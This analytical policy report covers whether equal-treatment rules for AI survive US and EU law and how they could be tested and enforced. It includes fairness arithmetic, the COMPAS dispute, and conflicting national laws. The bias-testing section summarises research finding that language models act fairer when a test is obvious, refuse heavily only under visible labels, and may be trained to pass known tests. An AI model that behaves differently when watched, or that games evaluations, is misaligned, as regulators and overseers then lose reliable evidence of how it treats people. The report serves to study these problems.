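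The claim most likely to survive in Colorado is about disclosure. Governments can usually make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, though courts disagree about how far this power extends beyond advertising. xAI argues that the bias reports required in 2024 were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, because they would have forced it to adopt Colorado's definition of discrimination. It suggests that the state could instead test models itself and publish the results.

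The 2026 Act requires developers to disclose information that is closer to plain fact. xAI may still object, since it made a similar claim against a California law that requires only summaries of training data, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

### The same argument against the federal government

If courts accept xAI's free speech argument, the Trump administration will have trouble with its own policy on "woke AI". Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) showed why in a July comment on the FTC's proposal to treat undisclosed ideological steering as deception. They rely on several of the cases xAI cites, including *Moody*, and reach the same conclusion about developers' choices and users' right to receive the results.

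They also deny that a model has an unaltered, truthful state that the FTC could make developers restore. A newly trained model only continues text, often strangely. To make it useful, developers must teach it which answers people prefer, and that requires value judgements.

The groups compare the proposal to an agency deciding that newspapers promise readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Most people would call that censorship. The FTC also lists correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity" as examples of distortion, so the groups think it has taken one side of a political argument. A later commission could use the same power against answers it disliked about vaccines or climate change. The majority in *Moody* also said a government may not correct what it sees as bias in private speech.

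The groups accept that the FTC can act against false advertising. It could do so, for example, if a company sold a chatbot as politically neutral but secretly trained it to support a party. But the usual remedy is to stop making the false claim, whereas the proposal would push the company to rebuild the model or admit to an ideology. The groups would prefer factual disclosures, perhaps including a model's standing instructions, which already exist in writing.

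The federal position is arguably weaker than Colorado's was. Colorado's 2024 duty of care applied to decisions about jobs, loans and the like, so the state could call it a rule about conduct. The FTC's proposal covers what chatbots tell people in general, which looks much more like speech.

### When the government is the customer

Governments have more freedom when they buy a model than when they regulate one. An agency has to decide what its own work says, and no developer has a right to sell to it. In 1991, for example, the Supreme Court let the federal government forbid counselling about abortion in family-planning projects it funded. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that Executive Order 14319 "may well be permissible" for models that agencies buy. They object to extending its list of disfavoured ideas, which includes unconscious bias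 and systemic racism, to models everyone else uses.

The government's freedom to set conditions on its spending ends when a condition reaches beyond what it is paying for. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the policy would have bound the groups in their other work too. By the same reasoning, an agency could demand a neutral version of a chatbot for its staff but couldn't require the developer to give the public the same version.

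Training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer might give everyone the government's version. Courts have not decided whether that side effect matters, but they have held that a government generally can't end a contract to punish the contractor for their opinions. The leading case, from 1996, involved a rubbish collector who had criticised county officials in Kansas.

A government must also comply with equal protection when it buys a model. The Supreme Court has applied strict scrutiny to racial preferences in federal contracts since 1995, and the same rule applies if a benefits office buys software that gives one race a lower weight. Within these limits, states can also set requirements for the software they buy. Colorado could put much of its abandoned 2024 Act into contracts for the software its own agencies use.

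### Does correcting for one group harm another?

The Supreme Court applies strict scrutiny whenever a government treats people differently by race, even to help a disadvantaged group. In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority reasoned that places are limited, so favoring some applicants disadvantages others. Jobs and donated organs are limited in the same way.

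xAI uses the decision to attack the diversity exception in Colorado's 2024 Act. It argues that a developer had to choose between facing liability for any disparity and building a model that favours diversity, which would be exempt. This overstates the exception, which covered only expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants. The federal government's argument is more serious because it doesn't need the exception. If companies are liable for unequal results, they have a reason to track race and adjust for it. But that is also true of Title VII and every other disparate-impact law.

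The main reply is that removing a biased measure isn't the same as preferring a group. Suppose a hiring tool has learned to deduct 10 points from graduates of historically Black colleges, and an employer is using it to fill two jobs. The applicants are Allen and Baker, who are Black, and Clark and Davis, who are white. Only Allen attended a historically Black college.

| Applicant | Tool as trained | Deduction removed | 10 points added for each Black applicant |
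|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 72 | 82 | 82 |
| Baker | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Clark | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Davis | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Hired | Clark and Davis | Allen and Clark | Allen and Baker |

Removing the deduction takes a job from Davis, but Davis had ranked above Allen only because of it. Adding points for race also takes a job from Clark and gives it to Baker, whom the tool had never marked down.

Employment law already draws a similar line. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting test scores or setting different pass marks by race or sex. In a 2009 case about a firefighters' exam, the Supreme Court held that a city could not throw out the results because of the top scorers' race unless it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it. Fixing a model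 before anyone applies looks like designing a test, whereas changing its ranking afterwards looks like throwing out the results.

The difficulty is that the developer in the example removed the deduction because it hurt Black applicants, so race was part of the motive. Lower courts have mostly allowed governments to act for such reasons if the new criteria themselves ignore race. A selective public school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam partly to admit a more diverse class, and the share of offers going to Asian Americans fell from 73% to 54%. An appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review it. Two justices wanted to review it, and a later majority could agree with them.

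These limits apply only to what governments do or require. A private company that removes the deduction voluntarily must comply with Title VII, but not with the Equal Protection Clause.

### Three hypothetical orders

A US government might order private hospitals and employers to use AI that favours citizens, ignores immigration status, or never corrects for race. Whether the order is constitutional depends on who issues it and what it covers.

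| Order | Likely result | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| A state requires a preference for citizens over permanent residents | Invalid | Largely settled |
| Congress requires a preference for citizens | Possibly valid | A guess |
| A state forbids the use of immigration status | Valid, except where federal law requires a check | Largely settled |
| A government forbids adding points for race | Valid | Largely settled |
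| A government forbids removing an input that disadvantages one race | Invalid from a state or president, and unclear from Congress | Partly a guess |
| A government makes private chatbots defend any of these policies | Invalid | A fairly safe guess |

In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down state laws that denied welfare to non-citizens or made them wait years for it. It has since allowed some exceptions, such as reserving police jobs for citizens. Appeals courts disagree about how much protection people on temporary visas have, and undocumented adults have less than permanent residents. But a state that ordered hospitals to give permanent residents half the weight of citizens would almost certainly lose in court.

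Congress has more freedom to treat non-citizens differently because it controls immigration. In 1976 the Supreme Court let it make non-citizens wait five years for part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. But limiting who gets public insurance is quite different from making a private hospital count a non-citizen's survival as half as important as a citizen's, and no court has considered an order like that.

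An order to ignore immigration status raises few equal protection problems because it treats people alike. States often protect more traits than federal law does, but they can't excuse employers from the federal duty to check that new workers are allowed to work.

An order to "never correct for race" could forbid adding points for race. Title VII already forbids that in employment tests, and in 2014 the Supreme Court upheld Michigan's ban on racial preferences in public university admissions. The order could instead require the employer to keep the 10-point deduction, which could force the employer to break Title VII. Neither a state nor a president can override Title VII, but Congress could change it. If Congress did, and developers could still remove bias against veterans or disabled people, Black applicants might argue that Congress had singled them out. That argument seems reasonable,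 but the 2014 decision weakened the precedents behind it.

The row on chatbots is a guess only because the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether chatbots' answers are speech. If they are, a government can't make a private chatbot argue for putting citizens first, just as it can't make a newspaper do so.

Equal protection protects much less against orders based on social status. The Supreme Court refused in 1973 to give poor people the special protection it gives racial minorities, so an order to favour wealthy patients would normally need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. A judge might find no such connection, but the government would start with the advantage.

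## Can an equal-treatment rule for AI be tested and enforced?

Even a rule that survives in court achieves little if nobody can tell whether an AI system obeys it. Inspectors can't verify equal treatment just by checking a system's inputs for the forbidden trait, because a system can treat people unequally without having the trait as an input. To detect this, an inspector usually needs data on the trait.

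### Why deleting the field isn't enough

In the two-patient example, the hospital removed citizenship from its files, but patient A still lost the treatment because of details such as an insurance code and missed check-ups. A model can combine such details, even though each may reveal little about citizenship by itself.

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are non-citizens. If 60 non-citizens and 45 citizens have a particular insurance code, a patient with that code has a 57% chance of being a non-citizen. Suppose also that half of the non-citizens and a tenth of the citizens have missed several check-ups, whatever their insurance. About 30 non-citizens and four or five citizens then have both the code and the missed check-ups, so a patient with both has an 87% chance of being a non-citizen.

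An inspector can look for proxies by training a second model to guess the deleted field from the remaining ones. If it guesses well, the deletion hid very little. But this doesn't prove that the hospital's own model relies on the remaining fields, and the hospital can't delete them all, because some, such as missed check-ups, may matter medically.

With language models, even the way someone writes can be a proxy for race. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although some of the same models described Black people favourably when asked about them directly.

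Deleting a field can also make a score less accurate for the people it should protect. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites early findings on a risk score for people under US federal court supervision. The same score meant about the same risk across races, but not for men and women. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk.

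### Testing needs the missing data

Comparing how often a model turns down citizens and non-citizens requires knowing each person's citizenship. A hospital that never recorded citizenship could ask its patients, but undocumented patients have good reasons not to answer. It could instead guess from names and postcodes, but wrong guesses hide part of the gap. Suppose a model turns down 30% of non-citizens and 20% of citizens, in groups of equal size. If the hospital puts a fifth of each group in the wrong category, it will measure rates of 28% and 22%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

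The exception in the EU's AI Act for finding and correcting bias is now in Article 4a, which the July 2026 amendment added. Developers and deployers may use sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary, and they must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
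- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Legislators argued about how strictly to limit such processing. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies urged them in January 2026 to allow it only when strictly necessary. The final agreement restored that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment still weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data.

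Two of the conditions could make testing harder. The developer usually has the model and the hospital has the patients' data, but the ban on sharing seems to stop the hospital from sending the developer a list of patients by ethnicity. The hospital must also delete the data, so it would have to collect everything again if bias returned after the developer retrained the model, which can happen.

Article 4a also allows most organisations (deployers, and developers of systems that aren't high-risk) to test for bias without requiring them to. It doesn't cover every status either. EU data protection law separately restricts the use of criminal records, and Article 4a doesn't lift those restrictions, so testing for bias against former prisoners may be harder than testing for bias against an ethnic group.

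### Which equality?

Suppose an inspector has all the data. The next difficulty is that a system can be equal by one measure and unequal by another.

A hypothetical benefits agency uses a model to flag claims that may contain errors. It has 1,000 claims from non-citizens and 1,000 from citizens. Non-citizens have to supply more documents, so more of their claims contain errors.

| | Non-citizens | Citizens |
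|---|---|---|
| Claims that contain an error | 500 | 200 |
| Errors that the model finds | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Claims that the model flags | 500 | 200 |
| Flags that turn out to be right | 80% | 80% |
| Error-free claims that the model flags | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A non-citizen who filled in everything correctly is four times as likely to be investigated as a citizen who did the same, even though the agency's model finds errors equally well in both groups and its flags are equally reliable for both.

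The agency's model has what researchers call predictive parity, meaning its flags are right equally often in each group. It lacks error rate balance, which requires every group to have the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed cases.

These two measures were the subject of a famous dispute about American courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups.

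Chouldechova showed why, using an equation that holds for any test of this kind:

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × d

Here p is the share of the group that has what the test looks for, v is the share of flags that are right, and d is the share of true cases that the test finds. The formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the non-citizens and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the citizens. If v and d are the same in two groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ, unless the test never raises a false alarm or never finds anybody. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even if v and d had been equal, the false alarm rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

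Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a score instead of a flag. Suppose the agency's scores are calibrated, which means that among claims with a score of 0.3, 30% contain an error in either group. The scores in each group then add up to its number of errors. Suppose also that error-free claims have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that claims with errors have the same average score, y. Then:

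- For non-citizens, 500x + 500y = 500, so y = 1 − x.
- For citizens, 800x + 200y = 200, so y = 1 − 4x.

Both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1, which would require a model that always correctly identifies which claims contain errors. Short of that, a more accurate model reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

A law that requires "equal treatment" of the two groups therefore has to specify what should be equal, and each choice has a drawback. The agency could reduce false alarms among non-citizens by flagging them only at a higher score, but it would then find fewer of their errors. It would also have to know who is a non-citizen and treat them differently, which an equal-treatment rule may forbid. If the law required it to flag the same share of each group, say 350 claims from each, it would have to miss at least 150 errors by non-citizens and flag at least 150 citizens who had made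 no errors.

The right choice depends on what happens to the people the model flags. If the agency only phones them to ask for a missing form, reliable flags may be enough. If it stops their payments, as the Dutch tax authority often did, false alarms matter more. Suppose flagged claimants wait 12 weeks for their money and everyone else waits two. Among people with error-free claims, non-citizens would then wait four weeks on average and citizens two and a half.

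Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so a legislature can't rely on her equation to make the choice. American agencies made such a choice in 1978, when they adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. They generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

All these calculations assume the error counts are accurate. But if officials have always checked non-citizens more closely, some of the difference between 500 and 200 may come from the extra checking.

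Groups with the same needs can also get different results. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a model gives less extreme scores to people whose outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose a fifth of long-term residents and a fifth of recent immigrants will need hospital care next year. The residents have detailed medical records, so the model can give 200 of every 1,000 a risk of 60% and the rest 10%. The immigrants have short records, so it gives all of them 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated. But if a clinic offers extra help to everyone above 50%, no immigrants will qualify.

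### Does a model behave differently when the label is visible?

Language models are harder to test because they may treat people fairly only when a question looks like a test of fairness. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, call this performative compliance. They gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas with two options each. In one, a teacher learns that a friend and colleague is bullying students, and can report the friend or stay silent. Human raters had decided which option was better for the person described, in this case silence.

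Each dilemma came in three versions. The neutral version did not mention anyone's race or sex. The labelled version described four people, for example as an Asian man or a Hispanic woman, and the model had to choose what to do for each of them as the person in the story. In the puzzle version, the model had to work out the same labels from clues, such as that two of the people had the same gender. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, as well as smaller ones that anyone can download. The full design had about 19,000 questions per model.

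The researchers counted how often a model chose the better option for a person in the neutral version but the worse one after learning who the person was.

| Person described | Turned against them, labelled version | Turned against them, puzzle version |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| Woman | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| Non-binary person | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| Asian | 10.9% | 15.2% |
| Black | 10.5% | 13.8% |
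| Hispanic | 11.7% | 17.4% |
| Muslim | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| White | 10.1% | 14.6% |

Across 13 models, the rate rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while changes in the person's favour became only 0.9 points more common. These averages exclude one other model, which refused too many questions. The models had nearly always solved the puzzles, so they weren't just mistaken about who was who.

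Shafiei and colleagues conclude that tests with explicit labels make models look fairer than they are, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The models became harsher towards every group, including men and white people, which doesn't necessarily mean they treat groups unequally. The rise was larger for Hispanic people (5.7 points) than for Black people (3.3 points), but such differences are small compared with the overall shift. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described has a bad role, so a choice that counts as turning against them, such as reporting a bully, is often the right one.

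Having to solve a puzzle also changes how some models behave. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the puzzles but made them about favourite numbers and letters, and conveyed race and sex through first names. This reproduced 85% to 100% of the original shift in three small models, so they were probably reacting mostly to the puzzle. The share was 19% in DeepSeek and 33% in Gemini, where hiding the label seems to matter more.

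Regulators can learn most from a version with names and no puzzle, because real files contain names. When Gemini 3 Flash was given labels, changes in the person's favour exceeded changes against them by 11.4 points, but when it was given names, changes against them exceeded those in their favour by 17.5 points. Names didn't always shift results in that direction, and Gemma 2, another Google model, became more favourable. But a regulator who tested Gemini only with labels would have concluded that it favoured people, when it often did the opposite with names.

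Visible labels can also make a model refuse questions that it would answer in practice. A small model from the company Cohere refused 91% of the questions about what to do when the labels were visible, and less than 1% when the labels were hidden behind a hard puzzle. It would therefore seem very cautious in an official test with visible labels, but would rank people with almost no refusals in actual use.

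An official test should describe the same people in several ways, including by name and with the kinds of details found in real files, and compare the groups each time. The regulator should also keep its test cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers will train their models to pass. Under China's standard, developers write their own test questions, so they have little reason to look for versions their models would fail.

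### Can training change a model's ranking?

A government could also order developers to train models towards values it has approved. The best evidence that this might work comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who measured the exchange rates between lives and also ran an experiment with a simulated citizens' assembly.

The researchers paired 373 possible outcomes into 12,746 questions and had a language model vote on each one as six simulated citizens. Each citizen had an age, sex, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and home state drawn from US census data, and the researchers randomly made each one a Democrat or a Republican.

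The researchers then retrained a small model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, on four-fifths of the questions. For each question, training adjusted the model to make this number as small as possible:

−p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

Here p is the share of citizens who voted for option A, and P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model picks A or B. The number is smallest when P(A) equals p. For example, if four of the six citizens voted for A, training pushed the model towards choosing A two-thirds of the time. A second term discouraged changes to how the model processed ordinary text, to preserve its other abilities.

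Retraining raised the model's agreement with the citizens' majority on the test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%, removing about two-thirds of the disagreements. The model's political bias also shrank, which suggests that retraining affected more than its answers to the exact questions in the training set.

This shows that a developer can change how a small model ranks outcomes, but not that the model will follow the new ranking when it makes decisions. When the researchers asked open questions, the retrained model named its highest-scoring option only 30% of the time, down from 36.6% before retraining. They also didn't report whether its exchange rates between people had moved closer to 1. And a model trained to treat groups equally on questions that name the groups may still respond to first names as it did before.

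The simulated assembly is also a poor substitute for a real one. Its citizens voted without discussion, and a language model predicted what people with their profiles would want, so the model's biases may have influenced the votes.

The method does not require a fair target. A developer could teach equal treatment by setting p to 0.5 whenever two options differ only in who benefits, or teach a priority rule by setting p to 1 whenever option A benefits citizens. So if training makes equal-treatment rules more practical, it probably also makes orders to favour someone more practical.

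### Three ways to enforce the rule

A regulator can inspect the model, audit the decisions made with it, or leave enforcement to people who sue the deployer. Cases from earlier sections show where each method works.

| Method | Where it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the model | The Dutch tax authority's model, which used nationality as an input | Proxies, and what staff do with the results |
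| Auditing decisions | Optum's tool, which understated Black patients' needs | Small groups, and the reason for a difference |
| Holding the deployer liable | Applicants who suspect bias and can afford to sue | People who never learn that a machine ranked them |

Inspection works best on simple systems. Anyone who reads the list of inputs to a scoring formula can see whether it includes nationality. A language model has billions of internal numbers, none of them labeled as nationality. But inspectors may not always have to rely on the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that they could predict large models' choices between outcomes from the models' internal activity, though they predicted smaller models' choices less accurately.

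Even a perfect inspection would cover only the model that the developer delivered. A hospital adds its own instructions, files and habits, any of which can change who gets treated. Inspectors also need access, and under the European Union's July amendment, public bodies that protect fundamental rights request a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products. EDRi lists these bodies' oversight among the safeguards that the amendment weakened or complicated.

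Audits cover the whole process, including the staff. In a paired test, the auditor submits the same file twice and changes only the person's status. This requires no data about real patients, and the auditor would quickly find a weight of 0.5 for non-citizens. The test would miss the lower forecast for patient A, because the file no longer contains citizenship and the insurance code would be the same both times. The auditor could also change the code, but would then have to decide which details are proxies for citizenship and which are legitimate medical information.

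The alternative is to compare real outcomes, which requires data on status, a choice of fairness measure, and a large sample. An auditor needs about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model turns down 25% of one group and 20% of another. A hospital that treats 100 undocumented patients a year would need 11 years to collect that many, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Regulators could combine data from many hospitals that use the same model, though this might confuse differences between models with differences between hospitals.

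Liability doesn't require the government to understand the model. If the deployer has to pay damages for discrimination, it has a reason to choose a good system, test it and watch how staff use it. But the incentive is weak when few victims sue. Suppose an employer's tool unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants, and five of them sue and win $50,000 each. The employer pays $250,000. If finding and fixing the bias would cost $400,000, leaving the tool alone is cheaper.

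Liability also depends on whom the law protects. In most of the United States, someone rejected by a hiring tool for being homeless has no discrimination claim, however good the evidence. Deployers often can't fix a model they bought, so a court may also need to hold the developer responsible, as Colorado's new Act allows.

Audits can offset some of the weaknesses of liability. A paired test by a regulator or a charity could give a claimant the facts needed to shift the burden of proof under European law. An employer that had never tested its system would then have little defence, which would give it a reason to run the tests that Article 4a permits but does not require.

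## How do global developers handle laws that conflict?

A developer that sells the same model in many countries must follow the laws of each. Most of these laws differ only in strictness, so the developer can obey them all by following the strictest. That doesn't work when one country requires the model to favour a group and another requires it to treat everyone alike.

### When obeying one law breaks another

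In the two-patient example, the hospital gave citizens a weight of 1 and could give non-citizens a different weight. Suppose one country has no rule about the weight for non-citizens, another allows anything from 0.8 to 1.25, and a third requires exactly 1. A developer that uses a weight of 1 everywhere complies with the law in all three. If a fourth country requires 0.5, no single weight complies in all four.

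The developer can still obey all four laws, at some extra cost, by selling the fourth country a version with a different setting, provided each law covers only hospitals in its own country. Obeying one law means breaking another only when both govern the same decision.

Defence companies have faced conflicting laws over human staff, and governments had to resolve the conflict by accommodating each other's rules. American rules on military technology required foreign companies to keep employees of certain nationalities away from controlled designs unless the US government had approved them. Australian law forbade employers to choose workers by nationality, so a company staffing an American project in Australia couldn't obey both. Australian tribunals exempted Boeing's Australian branch and others from the anti-discrimination laws at their request. In 2011 the US government loosened its rule,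 letting companies screen workers for ties to certain countries instead of relying on nationality alone.

### How far one country's law reaches

Legal conflicts become more likely when governments regulate companies abroad. The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model or system in the EU, wherever it is based. It also covers foreign developers and deployers if people in the EU use the system's output. A recruiter in Denver who uses AI to rank applicants for a client in Dublin may therefore have to follow both European and Colorado law.

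Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to change it or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two limits on the fine, €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. That would be 30% of its annual EU revenue if it made a tenth of its sales there, but only 6% if it made half of them there. The maximum fine is therefore largest, relative to EU revenue, for the companies that depend least on the EU market and can most easily leave it.

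The duties behind these powers do not expressly require a model to value people equally. Developers must document their general-purpose models, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Commission could argue that a model endangers fundamental rights at scale if it values some people far more than others, but it would have trouble proving this because the measured gap shrinks when someone rewords the question.

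Companies with hiring tools face greater risk from the rest of the Act. National authorities can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, for banned practices such as social scoring.

China can reach foreign companies more directly. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, the regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

### What companies have done

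When the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its consumers worldwide. People elsewhere had no legal claim to those rights, but their governments had little reason to object. One global policy works well in that situation, but it would fail if a government ordered companies to give foreigners fewer rights.

Developers can also make a separate version for each country. OpenAI offers governments customised versions of ChatGPT through its OpenAI for Countries programme, in coordination with the US government. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) gives an example few people would object to, a pilot for students in Estonia that adapts ChatGPT to the local curriculum and teaching methods.

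A version for the United Arab Emirates is more controversial. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a chatbot for the Emirati government. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The details weren't final, and Albergotti doesn't mention any rule about favouring Emiratis over foreigners.

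OpenAI published its rules on localisation the same day. In products offered directly to consumers, local versions may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". A chatbot that followed a monarchy's political line would seem to break this rule, but the Emirati version is for a government, so the rule may not apply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* leaves a similar gap. In it, the company pledges never to use system messages, its own standing instructions to the model, to compromise objectivity on purpose in products like ChatGPT. According to Albergotti, however, OpenAI makes local versions by further training an existing model, which the pledge, read literally, doesn't cover.

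A cheaper method is to put local instructions or filters on top of a shared model. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's Grok to undress women in photographs, X began blocking Grok from making images of real people in revealing clothes for users in countries where such images are illegal. The block could work without changing the underlying model.

Filters are much less useful for controlling how a model ranks people. Software can recognise a forbidden picture, but a score of 62 looks the same whether or not the applicant's nationality lowered it. Local instructions might change the score, but their effects are hard to predict, and users can sometimes prompt a model to ignore its restrictions.

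Some companies have obeyed a local law and told users about it. When Google opened a censored search engine in China in 2006, it displayed a notice whenever it had removed results. OpenAI promises that if a local law makes ChatGPT leave something out, each affected answer will identify the type of information omitted and the reason. In Albergotti's example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might be told that the request is illegal there.

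Such a notice lets the user look elsewhere for the missing information. Like the disclosures in the FTC's theory, it does little for a rejected applicant, and it wouldn't excuse an employer from an equal-treatment rule.

Withdrawal is the most drastic response. In 2010, after a cyberattack that it traced to China, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users to its site in Hong Kong. It never regained its place in the Chinese search market. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the data protection regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but returned four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. A developer can usually return after a disagreement about paperwork, but one that refuses to rank patients by citizenship would have to wait for the law to change.

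A developer can also sue, as xAI did in Colorado, where it won a suspension of enforcement before any judge had ruled on its arguments. But a court can strike down only its own country's laws, so a developer that defeated a state law in an American court would still have to obey the EU's.

When the conflict is with a government customer, the developer can refuse the contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose, because it would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. The dispute was not about ranking people, but a developer that refused an order to favour one group could also lose much more than one contract.

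### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, contains the most detailed published rules on local law. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The company also dropped most of its rules on style (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

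The update left the parts most relevant here largely unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the same "red-line principles", OpenAI's limits on how anyone may use its models, and the same basic order of authority. "Root" rules, which only OpenAI can write, come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from companies that build products on the model, and then those from users.

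The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to follow applicable law within the limits of its red lines. Which law applies may depend on where the user and the company building the product are. If a recruiter in Denver uses a Colorado company's product to rank a woman in Dublin, both are in Colorado. But OpenAI gives these two locations only as examples, so Irish law might apply too. The Model Spec doesn't explain what a model should do if the two laws conflict.

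The same version has a root rule on fairness. When a model helps with a decision, it shouldn't favour anyone because of demographic details or protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to score two identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, one by Mike and one by Maria, and the model should give both 5 out of 5.

A hospital therefore can't override the fairness rule with an instruction of its own, but a legislature apparently can. If a law gave non-citizens a weight of 0.5, the preference would be "legally required", and only OpenAI's red lines, which forbid persecution and "targeted or scaled exclusion", could prevent it. Halving the weight of every non-citizen in a national health system could well count as exclusion, while giving veterans five extra points presumably wouldn't. OpenAI doesn't define the term, so it would have to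 decide each case under pressure from the government concerned.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to respect the law and to weigh fairness and equality alongside other values. A deployer may not use Claude to discriminate illegally against its users. This protection depends on local law, and it doesn't cover a job applicant whose file an employer uploads, because the applicant isn't a user.

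Anthropic plans for bad laws by expecting Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, who would refuse to take part in something monstrous even if the law allowed it. Claude must also refuse to help any group, including a government or Anthropic itself, seize extreme and illegitimate power. These limits would cover an order to help persecute a minority. Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't settle what Claude should do about a milder order from an elected government, such as giving citizens modest priority on a waiting list. This approach lets Claude distinguish the two cases, but it makes the result harder to predict than a written rule would.

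Google's published principles have become less specific. In 2018, the company promised to avoid unjust effects on people related to characteristics such as race, nationality and income. In the 2025 version, it promises to avoid "unfair bias" but doesn't name any groups. Google also commits to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but doesn't explain what it would do if a national law contradicted them.

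xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions in May 2025. Those from that year deal with matters such as truth-seeking and the use of varied sources. They are silent on conflicting national laws and on how to weigh one group of people against another, so they don't explain why Grok 4 Fast came out as the most even-handed model in the exchange-rate tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek places its service under the law of mainland China in its terms of use. Those terms restrict what users may do, but they don't explain how a model should rank people or what DeepSeek would do if a foreign law contradicted a Chinese one.

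Even a clear policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models follow their own developers' published rules and found gaps of up to 20%. A government that accepts a developer's written policy as proof of equal treatment is assuming that the model is one of the more compliant ones, and unequal treatment is hard to spot.

### Models that nobody can recall

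All of these responses depend on the developer controlling the model. A developer loses that control if it publishes the weights, the internal numbers that training produced, because anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't add a filter to those copies for a new law, see how people are using them, or switch them off in one country.

A licence can restrict who may use a model's weights, but it can't disable copies. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models didn't grant usage rights to people and companies based in the EU. A company in Munich that used the models anyway would break the licence, but they would run just as well. Similarly, a European Commission order to withdraw a model can stop official distribution, but existing copies would still work.

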